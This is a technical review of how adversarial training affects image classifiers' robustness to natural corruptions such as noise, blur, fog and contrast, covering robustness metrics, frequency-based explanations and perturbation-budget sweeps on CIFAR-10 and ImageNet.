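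The same ratio can make a loss look small. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities and defined corruption robustness as corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. This ratio averaged 0.62 for 11 adversarially trained models and 0.66 for their ordinary counterparts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clean accuracy averaged 0.74 and 0.82. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 46% and 54% accuracy on corrupted images, so a loss of about eight points appears as a drop of only 0.04 in the ratio. The paper's summary of adversarial training lists reduced accuracy and class balance as drawbacks, but not reduced corruption robustness.

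### Effective robustness

Dividing by clean accuracy assumes that corrupted accuracy should change in proportion to it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates the relationship from data. In its example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on altered images, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the altered images, but the first might be doing better than expected from its clean accuracy.

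They call the difference between actual and expected accuracy effective robustness. To find the expected accuracy, they fit a line through the results of many models trained without any robustness method:

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}\left(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+k\right), \qquad \rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

acc₁ is accuracy on clean images and acc₂ is accuracy on the altered ones, both as fractions. The logit of an accuracy x is ln(x/(1−x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and expit converts it back into an accuracy. The slope w and the intercept k are fitted. If w is 1, the alteration divides every ordinary network's odds by the same number.

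Yin and colleagues' ordinary network gives one point on such a line but not the slope, so the result for their adversarially trained network depends on which line we assume. Corruption cuts the ordinary network's odds from 25.7 to 3.4, a factor of 7.6, and a slope of 1 applies the same factor to the adversarially trained network. That network starts with odds of 6.8, so its expected accuracy is 47.5% and its effective robustness is +33.5 points. A line that passes through 50% on both axes gives +13.6 points, so the network's average result is better than expected under either assumption. On fog, its effective robustness is +2.2 points with a slope of 1 and −5.9 points with the other line, so a 17-point loss of accuracy counts as a small gain in robustness only under the first assumption.

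The 50% line comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) proved that a simplified two-class problem produces one. They also fitted accuracy on each CIFAR-10-C corruption against clean accuracy. The fit explains 99% of the variation between networks on fog and 94% on brightness, but only 44% on Gaussian noise. Distance from a line means little when ordinary networks are scattered widely around it. The paper shows clear trends for eight corruptions, five of which are in Yin and colleagues' table: fog, brightness, snow, defocus blur and elastic distortion. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on all five. Effective robustness is therefore harder to measure on noise, where adversarial training helps most, than on corruptions where it hurts.

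Taori and colleagues add a safeguard that the constant-label network would fail. They also compute relative robustness, which is unrelated to relative mCE and is simply the change in accuracy on the altered images:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Here f′ is the network with the robustness method and f is the same network without it. They regard a method as useful only if both ρ and τ are positive. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network passes, with τ at +3.7 points, but on fog its τ is −17.3 points. Models pass one test and fail the other often enough to matter. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained ImageNet models averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness (ρ), but the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness (τ).

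The line also depends on which clean test set supplies acc₁. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer CIFAR-10-style test set, the ImageNet networks looked more robust after controlling for CIFAR-10 accuracy and less robust after controlling for ImageNet accuracy. Controlling for both reduced their apparent advantage from 3.9 points to 0.6. The choice of clean test set needs the same care when an adversarially trained network has seen extra training data.

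### Matching the score to the use

Someone choosing a network to run on damaged images needs to know its accuracy on those images, weighted by how often each kind of damage occurs. Equal weights for the 15 corruptions stand in for frequencies that nobody has measured. The average should also include clean images. In Yin and colleagues' example, the adversarially trained network gains 3.7 points on corrupted images and loses 9.0 on clean ones, so it is more accurate overall only if at least about 71% of the images are corrupted, a threshold that none of the normalized scores gives.

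The mCE with an ordinary network as baseline suits an engineer who is replacing that network and wants to know where failures will multiply. Going from 5% to 13% error on brightened images means about two and a half times as many mistakes, which may matter a great deal if the rest of a system depends on the 5% rate. However, this version of the mCE is a poor summary of total errors. With AlexNet as the baseline, the mCE is closer to a plain average and more useful for comparing results across ImageNet papers.

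The drop from clean to corrupted accuracy, and the scores built on it, measure only how much a clean test result overstates accuracy on corrupted images, so they cannot show which network to use. Effective robustness lets researchers test whether a training method does more than move a network along the usual trend between clean and corrupted accuracy, but it requires a well-fitted trend line.

Recent proposals mostly combine these ideas. Hesse and colleagues' QUBA score expresses each of their nine qualities as a number of standard deviations from the average model, then averages them with weights the user can change. Clean accuracy is one of the nine, so a fall in it lowers the score directly. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for models that estimate missing sensor readings, replaces the AlexNet-style baseline with a predictor that always outputs the mean. That predictor's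 error does not change with the severity of the damage, so it cannot skew the weights. *BRUCE* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about scientific images, adds a penalty for answers that change from right to wrong, since overall accuracy can hide these changes.

Other papers report several scores. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in photographs, gives the absolute error on corrupted images, the percentage increase over clean error, and an mCE. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) compares mCE, relative mCE and a score fitted to clean error, and warns that a change in clean error can improve a degradation score without lowering the error on corrupted data. The same can happen on images when adversarial training raises clean error.

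A paper on adversarial training should report clean accuracy and accuracy on every corruption at every severity, for the adversarially trained network and for an ordinary one with the same architecture and training recipe. Readers can then compute average accuracy, both kinds of mCE and the approximate share of accuracy lost. If the paper gives an mCE, it should also give the baseline's errors. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the average corruption error beside the mCE and names the source of its AlexNet figures, which matters because researchers have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways. If the paper gives an effective robustness score, it should also give the fitted line, the number of ordinary networks behind it and the quality of the fit for each corruption. To compute the exact share of images lost, readers need the number of images that the network classifies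 correctly when clean but wrongly when corrupted, which only the researchers who ran the networks can supply.

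## Do image frequencies explain the gains and losses?

Image frequencies only partly explain the gains and losses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training makes a network depend more on broad patterns of light and dark and less on fine detail, which accounts for much of its gain on noise and blur. Yin and colleagues proposed this explanation and also applied it to the losses on fog and contrast. The evidence for this second use is much weaker, and one of their own experiments gives good reason to doubt it.

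### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness changes from place to place in an image. Take a row of four pixels with brightness 8, 4, 6 and 2. The row is the sum of three simpler ones:

| Component | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Average brightness | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| One slow wave across the row | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| The fastest possible wave | 2, −2, 2, −2 |

The Fourier transform finds such components for any image. In two dimensions, they are patterns of parallel stripes, each with a direction, a strength (its amplitude) and a position (its phase). On a CIFAR-10 image, the lowest-frequency stripes complete one cycle across the 32 pixels, and the highest-frequency stripes complete 16, switching between light and dark at every pixel. Low frequencies represent the sky, the ground and the rough outline of an object, while high frequencies represent fur, sharp edges and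 grain.

The energy of an image, or of a change to an image, is the sum of its squared values. The energies of the components add up to the total, which in the example is 100 + 4 + 16 = 120. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so Yin and colleagues classify a corruption as high-frequency or low-frequency by comparing it with ordinary photographs.

By that standard, Gaussian noise is high-frequency, because its energy is the same at all frequencies. Blur removes fine detail, so its change is also mostly high-frequency. Fog adds a smooth haze, which is mostly low-frequency. Lowering the contrast shrinks every pixel's distance from the average brightness by the same factor, so the change is a faint negative of the image and, like the image, mostly low-frequency.

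Both low and high frequencies help a network identify objects. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. Networks given only low frequencies reached over 30% accuracy, although the images looked like blobs of colour. Those given only high frequencies reached over 50%, using detail almost invisible to a person. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including one that noise easily destroys.

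### The Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map shows which frequencies a network is sensitive to. Yin and colleagues make one as follows.

1. Choose a frequency (i, j), the number of cycles across and down the image, and build the stripe pattern U with that frequency. Scale it so that its ℓ2 norm is 1.
2. Multiply the pattern by a fixed number v, so that every frequency gets a change of the same size.
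3. Pick a sign r, either +1 or −1, at random, and add the pattern to the image. Treat each colour channel separately.
4. Run the network on many images altered this way and record its error rate.
5. Repeat for every frequency and plot each error rate at position (i, j), with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

The altered image is

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

For CIFAR-10, the norm v was 4, which changes a typical value by about 32 steps out of 255 when spread over the 1,024 pixels of a colour channel. Each error rate came from 1,000 test images. For ImageNet, v was 15.7, or about 18 steps, and the test used the whole validation set.

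The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies, but they also shrank the region of low error at the centre of the map, a loss the paper calls subtle but distinct. Gaussian augmentation produced the same pattern on ImageNet. That comparison did not include an adversarially trained network, so the paper's evidence about adversarial training comes from CIFAR-10 alone.

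### Adding and removing frequencies

Real corruptions contain many frequencies at once, so Yin and colleagues also tested noise confined to a chosen range of frequencies. They filtered Gaussian noise to that range, rescaled it to an ℓ2 norm of 8 and added it to each CIFAR-10 test image. The narrowest low-frequency range contained only the average brightness and waves with at most one cycle in each direction. On that noise, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained network or the one trained on Gaussian noise, but those two did far better on high-frequency noise.

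They then reversed the test by filtering the network's input. A low-pass front end removes high frequencies from every image before it reaches the network, in both training and testing. A high-pass front end removes the lowest frequencies. If a preference for low frequencies causes the pattern of gains and losses, a low-pass front end should reproduce that pattern without adversarial training. The table gives the change in CIFAR-10-C accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the ordinary network, calculated from the paper's results.

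| | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training | Low-pass front end | High-pass front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | −2.6 | −9.0 | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| Three noises | +24.9 | +13.7 | +5.7 | −15.5 |
| Five blurs | +5.3 | +6.8 | +13.6 | −10.3 |
| Fog | −18.0 | −17.3 | −8.1 | −1.9 |
| Contrast | −25.2 | −5.3 | −13.1 | −4.2 |
| All 15 corruptions | +5.6 | +3.7 | +5.7 | −9.7 |

The low-pass front end gains and loses on the same kinds of corruption as adversarial training, with gains on noise and blur and losses on fog and contrast. On average, this simple filter beats adversarial training by two points. The high-pass front end hurts performance on every corruption, but much more on noise and blur than on fog.

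Frequencies explain the size of the gain on noise less well. The low-pass filter keeps only 225 of the 1,024 frequencies, so it removes more than three quarters of the energy of Gaussian noise, yet its gain on noise is less than half that of adversarial training. Ignoring high frequencies therefore can't be the only reason adversarially trained networks handle noise better. They must also be less sensitive to noise in the frequencies they still use.

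The same filters give clearer results on ImageNet. The low-pass front end lost 16.8 points on fog and 9.8 on contrast, while the high-pass one gained 7.4 and 4.6. On frosted-glass blur, the low-pass front end gained 18.1 points and the high-pass one lost 7.3. Removing the lowest frequencies thus makes an ImageNet network better at recognizing objects in fog, as the frequency account predicts.

To cover all corruptions at once, Yin and colleagues measured how much of each corruption's energy is at high frequencies. With C(X) for the corrupted image and H for a filter that keeps the 27 × 27 block of highest frequencies, the fraction is

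$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

averaged over images and severities. Pure Gaussian noise scores about 71%, since the block covers that share of the spectrum. They plotted each network's change in accuracy against this fraction and fitted a line. For adversarial training, Gaussian augmentation and the low-pass front end, the lines rise, so the gains go to corruptions with more high-frequency energy and the losses to those with less. A score built from energy alone leaves out a good deal, however. It treats added detail (noise) and deleted detail (blur) alike, although a network that ignores fine detail is protected from both for different reasons.

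### Why adversarial training would favour low frequencies

A toy classifier with two inputs shows how the shift can happen. Suppose each image consists of one number for its low frequencies and one for its high frequencies, and the label y is +1 or −1. The low-frequency number has mean y and variance 1. The high-frequency number has mean 0.1y and variance 0.01. Its mean and standard deviation are both ten times smaller in size, so the two numbers are equally informative about the label.

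A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of the weighted sum of the two bands. Their means are μ = (1, 0.1), and Σ is the diagonal matrix of their variances, 1 and 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 10), so the classifier multiplies the faint band by ten to make full use of it.

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can lower the score of the correct label by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Adversarial training therefore chooses w to make this ratio as large as possible:

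$$\frac{w^\top\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\, w}}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that grows with ε. Adversarial training has the same effect as adding λ to both variances. With λ = 1, which corresponds to ε of about 0.51, the low band's variance doubles, but the high band's becomes 101 times as large. The weights become (0.50, 0.099), and the classifier all but stops using the high band.

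The next table shows what two different pushes towards the wrong answer then do. The margin is the average score of the correct label.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (low, high) | (1, 10) | (0.50, 0.099) |
| Share of the margin from the high band | 50% | 2% |
| Margin lost to a push of 0.1 in the high band | 50% | 2% |
| Margin lost to a push of 0.5 in the low band | 25% | 49% |
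| Accuracy without a push | 92.1% | 84.6% |
| Accuracy after the high-band push | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy after the low-band push | 85.6% | 69.8% |

This small model reproduces the main results on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, makes high-band damage almost harmless, and makes low-band damage worse, because the classifier no longer has high-band evidence to support the low-band evidence. Such a large shift in the weights depends on the assumption that the ordinary classifier relies heavily on a faint signal.

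### Attacks and datasets

If ordinary networks rely on faint high-frequency signals, attacks on them should exploit high frequencies. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image and averaged the spectra of the changes that fooled the network. For the ordinary network, the energy was spread evenly over all frequencies, so the attacks had a much larger share of high-frequency energy than photographs do. For the adversarially trained network, the energy was concentrated in low frequencies, as it is in natural images.

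Filtering out high frequencies would not solve the problem of adversarial examples, because the ordinary network is fragile at almost every frequency and an attacker could use the remaining ones. Yin and colleagues offered this as the reason defences based on JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, had failed.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) argues that the image frequencies adversarial attacks use depend on the dataset. The paper measures how much altering each frequency would change a network's top score. Normally trained CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted this sensitivity to low ones. Normally trained ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated their sensitivity there further.

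The difference persisted when they shrank the larger photographs and when they replaced ResNet-18 with VGG-16, so neither image size nor architecture seems to be the cause. A separate experiment showed that the effect of removing low frequencies during training depends on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues randomly deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, then tested on images with all frequencies intact. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

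Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a more direct measure. Instead of adding stripes and counting errors, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and take its Fourier transform. They prove that the result equals the gradient with respect to the image's own Fourier components, provided that the transform preserves lengths. A network's sensitivity at frequency k is then

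$$P_k = \frac{\text{squared size of the gradient at frequency } k}{\text{squared size of the gradient at all frequencies except zero}}$$

Ordinarily trained networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, middle frequencies on ImageNet, and low frequencies on photographs of house numbers. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets. The spectra of the attacks closely matched these sensitivities, as expected, because PGD follows the gradient. An attack's spectrum therefore mainly reflects the sensitivities of the network under attack.

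Architecture also matters, at least on some tests. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 networks and then passed the altered images through low-pass filters of increasing width. On convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet) without adversarial training, the lowest frequencies of the attack did no harm. Accuracy rose to about 40% as the filter let in more detail, then fell to zero once it let in the high frequencies of the attack. The attack already did damage at low and middle frequencies on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and on adversarially trained convolutional networks. The 40% does not measure how well a filter would protect a network, because the attacker did not know about the filter.

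More recent work is consistent with this. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the spectra of PGD attacks and finds that an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet relies less on high frequencies than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network does, but more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained transformer does.

These differences between datasets could explain why the noise gains seen on CIFAR-10 disappeared in Rusak and colleagues' ImageNet tests. If the high-band mean in the toy model is 0.02 instead of 0.1, the ordinary weights are (1, 2) and the high band supplies only 4% of the margin, which leaves little for adversarial training to shift to the low band. A low-band push of 0.5 removes 48% of the margin before adversarial training and 50% after it.

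By the same reasoning, adversarial training should have done little extra harm on foggy ImageNet photographs, but accuracy on fog collapsed in Rusak and colleagues' tests. Image frequencies can explain either the missing noise gains or the collapse on fog, but it is hard to see how they explain both.

### Fog and contrast

If a network fails on fog because it is sensitive to low frequencies, then training it on low-frequency noise should help. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They measured the typical size of the change that fog makes at each frequency, then generated random noise with the same sizes. This "fog noise" has the same average spectrum as fog but none of its other structure. They trained a network with fog noise added to its images and tested it on the benchmark's fog (accuracy in %):

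| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training with fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Training on fog noise made the network worse on fog at every severity, by 5 points at the mildest and 28 at the strongest. Yet the heat map showed that the network had become more resistant to low-frequency stripes. So resisting added patterns at fog's frequencies does not make a network resistant to fog.

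Maiya and colleagues read Yin and colleagues as claiming that training on low-frequency changes does not protect a network against those frequencies. They objected that networks trained on attacks confined to one frequency band, including the low band, resisted attacks in that band. The two results are compatible, since the fog-noise network also became more robust to low-frequency patterns. It failed on fog itself, which Maiya and colleagues did not test.

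Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, where photographs have little energy, but not low ones, which it needs. This is plausible, but it better explains why adversarial training might fail to help than why it does harm.

Averaged over the five severities, the fog-noise network scored 75.5% on fog, compared with 71.9% for Gaussian augmentation, 72.6% for adversarial training and 90.0% for the ordinary network. The first three were trained with added patterns at quite different frequencies but scored within four points of each other, so the frequency of the added pattern seems to matter little for fog. All three methods teach the network to ignore patterns added to an image. Fog and low contrast make the object itself faint, and a network that has learned to ignore faint patterns may ignore the object too.

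This is a conjecture, but contrast gives a reason to take it seriously. Lowering the contrast weakens every frequency by the same factor, so the balance between low and high frequencies stays the same. In the toy model, halving both inputs halves the score without changing its sign, so neither classifier makes more errors. A preference for low frequencies therefore cannot by itself explain a loss on contrast, but a real network that ignores weak signals could have such a loss.

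Krishnamachari and colleagues provide the most direct test, although they designed it for another purpose. They added a penalty to ordinary training that pushes a network's sensitivity into the lowest third of frequencies. The penalty acts on the share of the gradient at each frequency and does not limit the gradient's overall size. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 25 classes of ImageNet and tested them on corruptions at the second severity (accuracy in %):

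| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget of 3 | 81.8 | 13.7 | 18.5 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 84.8 | 35.0 | 27.1 |
| Low-frequency penalty, weight 0.5 | 84.4 | 43.5 | 42.4 |
| Low-frequency penalty, weight 1 | 83.8 | 46.7 | 46.6 |

Accuracy on fog and contrast collapsed with adversarial training but not with the penalty, even though the penalized networks depend on low frequencies at least as much. When the researchers removed all but the lowest frequencies from the test images, the network with a penalty weight of 0.5 scored 67.8%, while the adversarially trained one scored 54.3% and the ordinary one 54.2%. So a network can rely strongly on low frequencies without losing accuracy in fog. The test covers a small set of classes and a single severity, but it suggests that reliance on low frequencies is not the main cause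 of the fog losses.

The low-pass front end did lose accuracy on fog and contrast, which seems to contradict this result. But a filter removes the high frequencies, whereas a penalty only discourages the network from using them, so a penalized network can still use some fine detail when fog obscures the rest.

### AutoAugment

Results with AutoAugment are strong evidence against the idea, encouraged by the frequency account, that a network has a fixed amount of robustness to divide between high and low frequencies. AutoAugment is a set of image transformations, such as rotations and colour changes, that a search algorithm chose because training on them raised clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast transformations, which overlap with the corruption benchmark, and trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with the rest.

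Average accuracy on the 15 corruptions reached 86.1%, about nine points above ordinary training and five above adversarial training. The mCE was 64, with the ordinary network set at 100. Accuracy rose at both ends of the frequency spectrum, by 17.6 points on the three noises, 4.7 on fog and 13.0 on contrast. Clean accuracy also rose slightly. Among the corruptions, accuracy fell only on pixelation, by 2.5 points.

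On ImageNet, with 12 corruptions applied directly to the images, AutoAugment raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 58.8%. Gaussian augmentation raised it to 57.4%, but lost about ten points on fog, where AutoAugment gained eight. AutoAugment's heat map had the largest region of low error around the centre, though Yin and colleagues point out that AutoAugment also made the network more fragile at some frequencies.

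They concluded that training on varied changes avoids the trade-off created by training on a single kind. Another of their experiments supports this. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained a network on the other corruptions and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on unseen fog was 90.6%, compared with 90.0% for the ordinary network. Accuracy on unseen contrast changes was 90.2%, compared with 82.3%. Training on noise and blur did not reduce accuracy on fog when the training also included other kinds of corruption.

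### Do frequency measures predict accuracy?

A good explanation should also let researchers predict a network's accuracy on corrupted images from its frequency profile. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) tested this on many networks, using several measures. The CIFAR-10 networks differed in architecture, data augmentation and pruning, which removes a share of a network's weights. The ImageNet set included 28 ordinary networks, five from a leaderboard for corruption robustness, and 33 versions of CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and captions.

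Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' new measures use the phase and amplitude of each Fourier component. The phases hold most of what makes an image recognizable, such as the position of edges, while the amplitudes mostly hold overall statistics. The researchers changed one image's amplitudes towards those of another in 100 small steps and kept its phases, so that a person could still recognize the object. They recorded how erratically the network's predictions changed along the way and how many steps passed before its answer changed. A second version did the same with the phases, which makes the object unrecognizable.

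For the CLIP models, the amplitude measures often explained 90% or more of the variation between models in accuracy on corrupted images. For the CIFAR-10 networks, they left most of the differences unexplained on high-frequency corruptions and on some mid-frequency ones. No measure, including clean accuracy, was consistently the best predictor. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also found that networks did better when the spectrum of the changes made to their training images resembled that of the test corruption, for instance when they trained on Gaussian noise and were tested on impulse noise, though the fog-noise experiment shows that this rule has exceptions.

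A shift towards low frequencies also does not predict robustness among adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Liu and colleagues gave each network a frequency-bias score, where a lower score means more reliance on low frequencies. Adversarial training lowered the score for every architecture, including from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50 and from 24.9 to 20.8 for Swin-L, a large vision transformer. Nearly all of these networks still became less robust to natural changes.

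Researchers still use heat maps as a diagnostic. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), a paper on training sparse networks, reports smaller losses across the CIFAR-10 heat map and better accuracy on corrupted images from 100 ImageNet classes. It leaves the link between the two results to future work, which is reasonable because the datasets differ so much.

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to models that take both images and text. It uses a test from human vision research that measures how faint a striped pattern can be before a viewer stops detecting it. When noise of equal strength was added at different frequencies, two sizes of InternVL3 lost the most accuracy at the frequencies where they could detect the faintest stripes.

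None of these measures shows whether a change in frequency preference causes robustness or only accompanies it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this for adversarial attacks in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which makes them somewhat harder to attack. Across these networks and their controls, robustness to attacks correlated strongly with reliance on the lowest frequencies (rank correlation 0.87) and even more strongly with reliance on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image (0.98).

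Shao and colleagues then directly trained new networks to prefer those bands by scrambling the phases of all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. A preference for the middle band made the networks easier to attack, despite the correlation of 0.98. A preference for low frequencies helped a little, but far less than imitating the visual cortex did, even though it changed the networks' frequency profile much more. They concluded that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning better features. They did not study adversarially trained networks or test fog, but their results suggest caution about inferring causes from heat maps.

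## How large should the training perturbation be, and in which norm?

For natural corruptions, the best training perturbation is much smaller than those researchers use to defend against attacks, and the ℓ2 norm does slightly better than the ℓ∞ norm. A well-chosen perturbation size raises average corruption accuracy by about nine percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by only about one point on ImageNet.

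Kireev and colleagues objected that the early negative results, including those of Rusak and colleagues, came from reused networks. Those networks had been trained with perturbation budgets that suited adversarial attacks, and nobody had checked whether the same budgets also suited fog or noise.

### The budget sweep on CIFAR-10

Kireev and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-18 at each of several budgets, from 0.1/255 to 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and from 0.01 to 1 in the ℓ2 norm. Apart from the attacks, they augmented the training images only with random crops and mirroring, so the networks saw none of the test corruptions. Ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual 8/255 lowered it slightly, to 73.8%. The best ℓ2 budget, 0.1, gave 83.4%. The pattern was nearly the same for a larger network, Wide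 ResNet-28-10, which scored 75.6% with ordinary training, 84.8% with the best ℓ∞ budget and 85.5% with the best ℓ2 budget.

The average hides large differences between corruptions. The table gives accuracy (in %) for some of them at different ℓ2 budgets:

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
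| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
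| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

The best budget for impulse noise is ten times the best budget for frost. Performance on fog and contrast drops at every budget, even at 0.01, which lets the adversary change a single colour value by less than three steps out of 255. Overly large budgets therefore make these drops worse but do not cause them.

At the best budget, twelve of the fifteen corruptions improve, while brightness, fog and contrast get worse. The three noise corruptions account for about two thirds of the total gain, and the twelve non-noise corruptions improve by 3.7 points on average. Kireev and colleagues write that ℓ2 adversarial training helps every group of corruptions, but their figures for individual corruptions show a small loss on weather, from 86.3% to 85.8%, because the loss on fog cancels the gains on snow and frost.

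In Kireev and colleagues' check with the spare corruptions, three of the four best budgets (two norms on two datasets) stayed the same. The check is fairly weak because the spare set includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which closely resemble test corruptions. A better reason not to worry about tuning on the test set is that any ℓ2 budget from 0.08 to 0.2 gives an accuracy between 82.9% and 83.4%, so picking the best one adds little.

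Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, ran a separate sweep of ℓ∞ training budgets up to 12/255 and tested on all 19 CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Their ResNet-18 did best at 2/255, with 82.0%, and almost as well at 1/255, with 81.8%. Above 2/255, its accuracy fell steadily, to 75.5% at 8/255. Their Wide ResNet-28-10, trained only at even-numbered budgets, also did best at 2/255, with 84.0%. The gains over ordinary training in this sweep, about 16 points for ResNet-18, are not credible because the ordinary network trained for only 50 epochs and reached 85.6% on clean images, while the network trained at 1/255 reached 92.3%. The comparison between budgets doesn't depend on that baseline.

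The sweeps do not explain why Ford and colleagues found a gain at 8/255 (80.9%) while Kireev and colleagues found a small loss. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and different training settings. The settings probably matter more, since the larger network was only 1.2 points ahead at 8/255 in Sridhar and colleagues' sweep. So whether 8/255 helps or hurts on CIFAR-10-C depends on the recipe, but smaller budgets did better in both sweeps.

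### Why a middle budget does best

Corruption accuracy is clean accuracy minus the drop that corruption causes. A larger budget reduces both, so the best budget is the one beyond which clean accuracy falls faster than the drop shrinks. Sridhar and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 make the trade visible:

| ℓ∞ training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
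| 1/255 | 92.3 | 81.8 | 10.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.8 | 82.0 | 9.8 |
| 3/255 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 8.9 |
| 4/255 | 89.1 | 80.2 | 8.9 |
| 8/255 | 83.6 | 75.5 | 8.2 |
| 12/255 | 76.5 | 69.4 | 7.1 |

Going from 1/255 to 2/255 costs 0.5 points of clean accuracy and shrinks the drop by 0.6, a tiny net gain. Going from 2/255 to 3/255 costs 1.6 points and shrinks the drop by only 0.9. After that, the drop barely moves while clean accuracy keeps falling. (The paper lists two sets of clean accuracies. The table uses the set that fits the other results, since in the other set the network trained at 1/255 is more accurate on brightened images than on clean ones.)

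The drop stops shrinking partly because, at 3/255, the network has already made most of its gains on noise, while its accuracy on fog and contrast is still falling.

Sridhar and colleagues offer an explanation based on ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. A corruption does more harm when it pushes a unit's input across zero, which happens more easily if the input was already close to zero. On corrupted images, the average input to the last ReLU layer was further from zero in networks with small training budgets. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't explain why a small budget would have that effect.

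### Why ℓ2 did better than ℓ∞

ℓ2 has a small but consistent advantage over ℓ∞ of 0.7 points for both CIFAR-10 networks and for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Part of the CIFAR-10 difference may come from how the searched budgets were spaced. Near the optimum, the ℓ∞ budgets were 0.5/255, 1/255 and 2/255, while the ℓ2 budgets were closer together. Halving or doubling the best ℓ2 budget loses between 0.5 and 1.5 points, so the ℓ∞ search could have missed the best budget by enough to account for some of the difference. That can't explain the ImageNet-100 result, where the search covered more ℓ∞ budgets than ℓ2 budgets.

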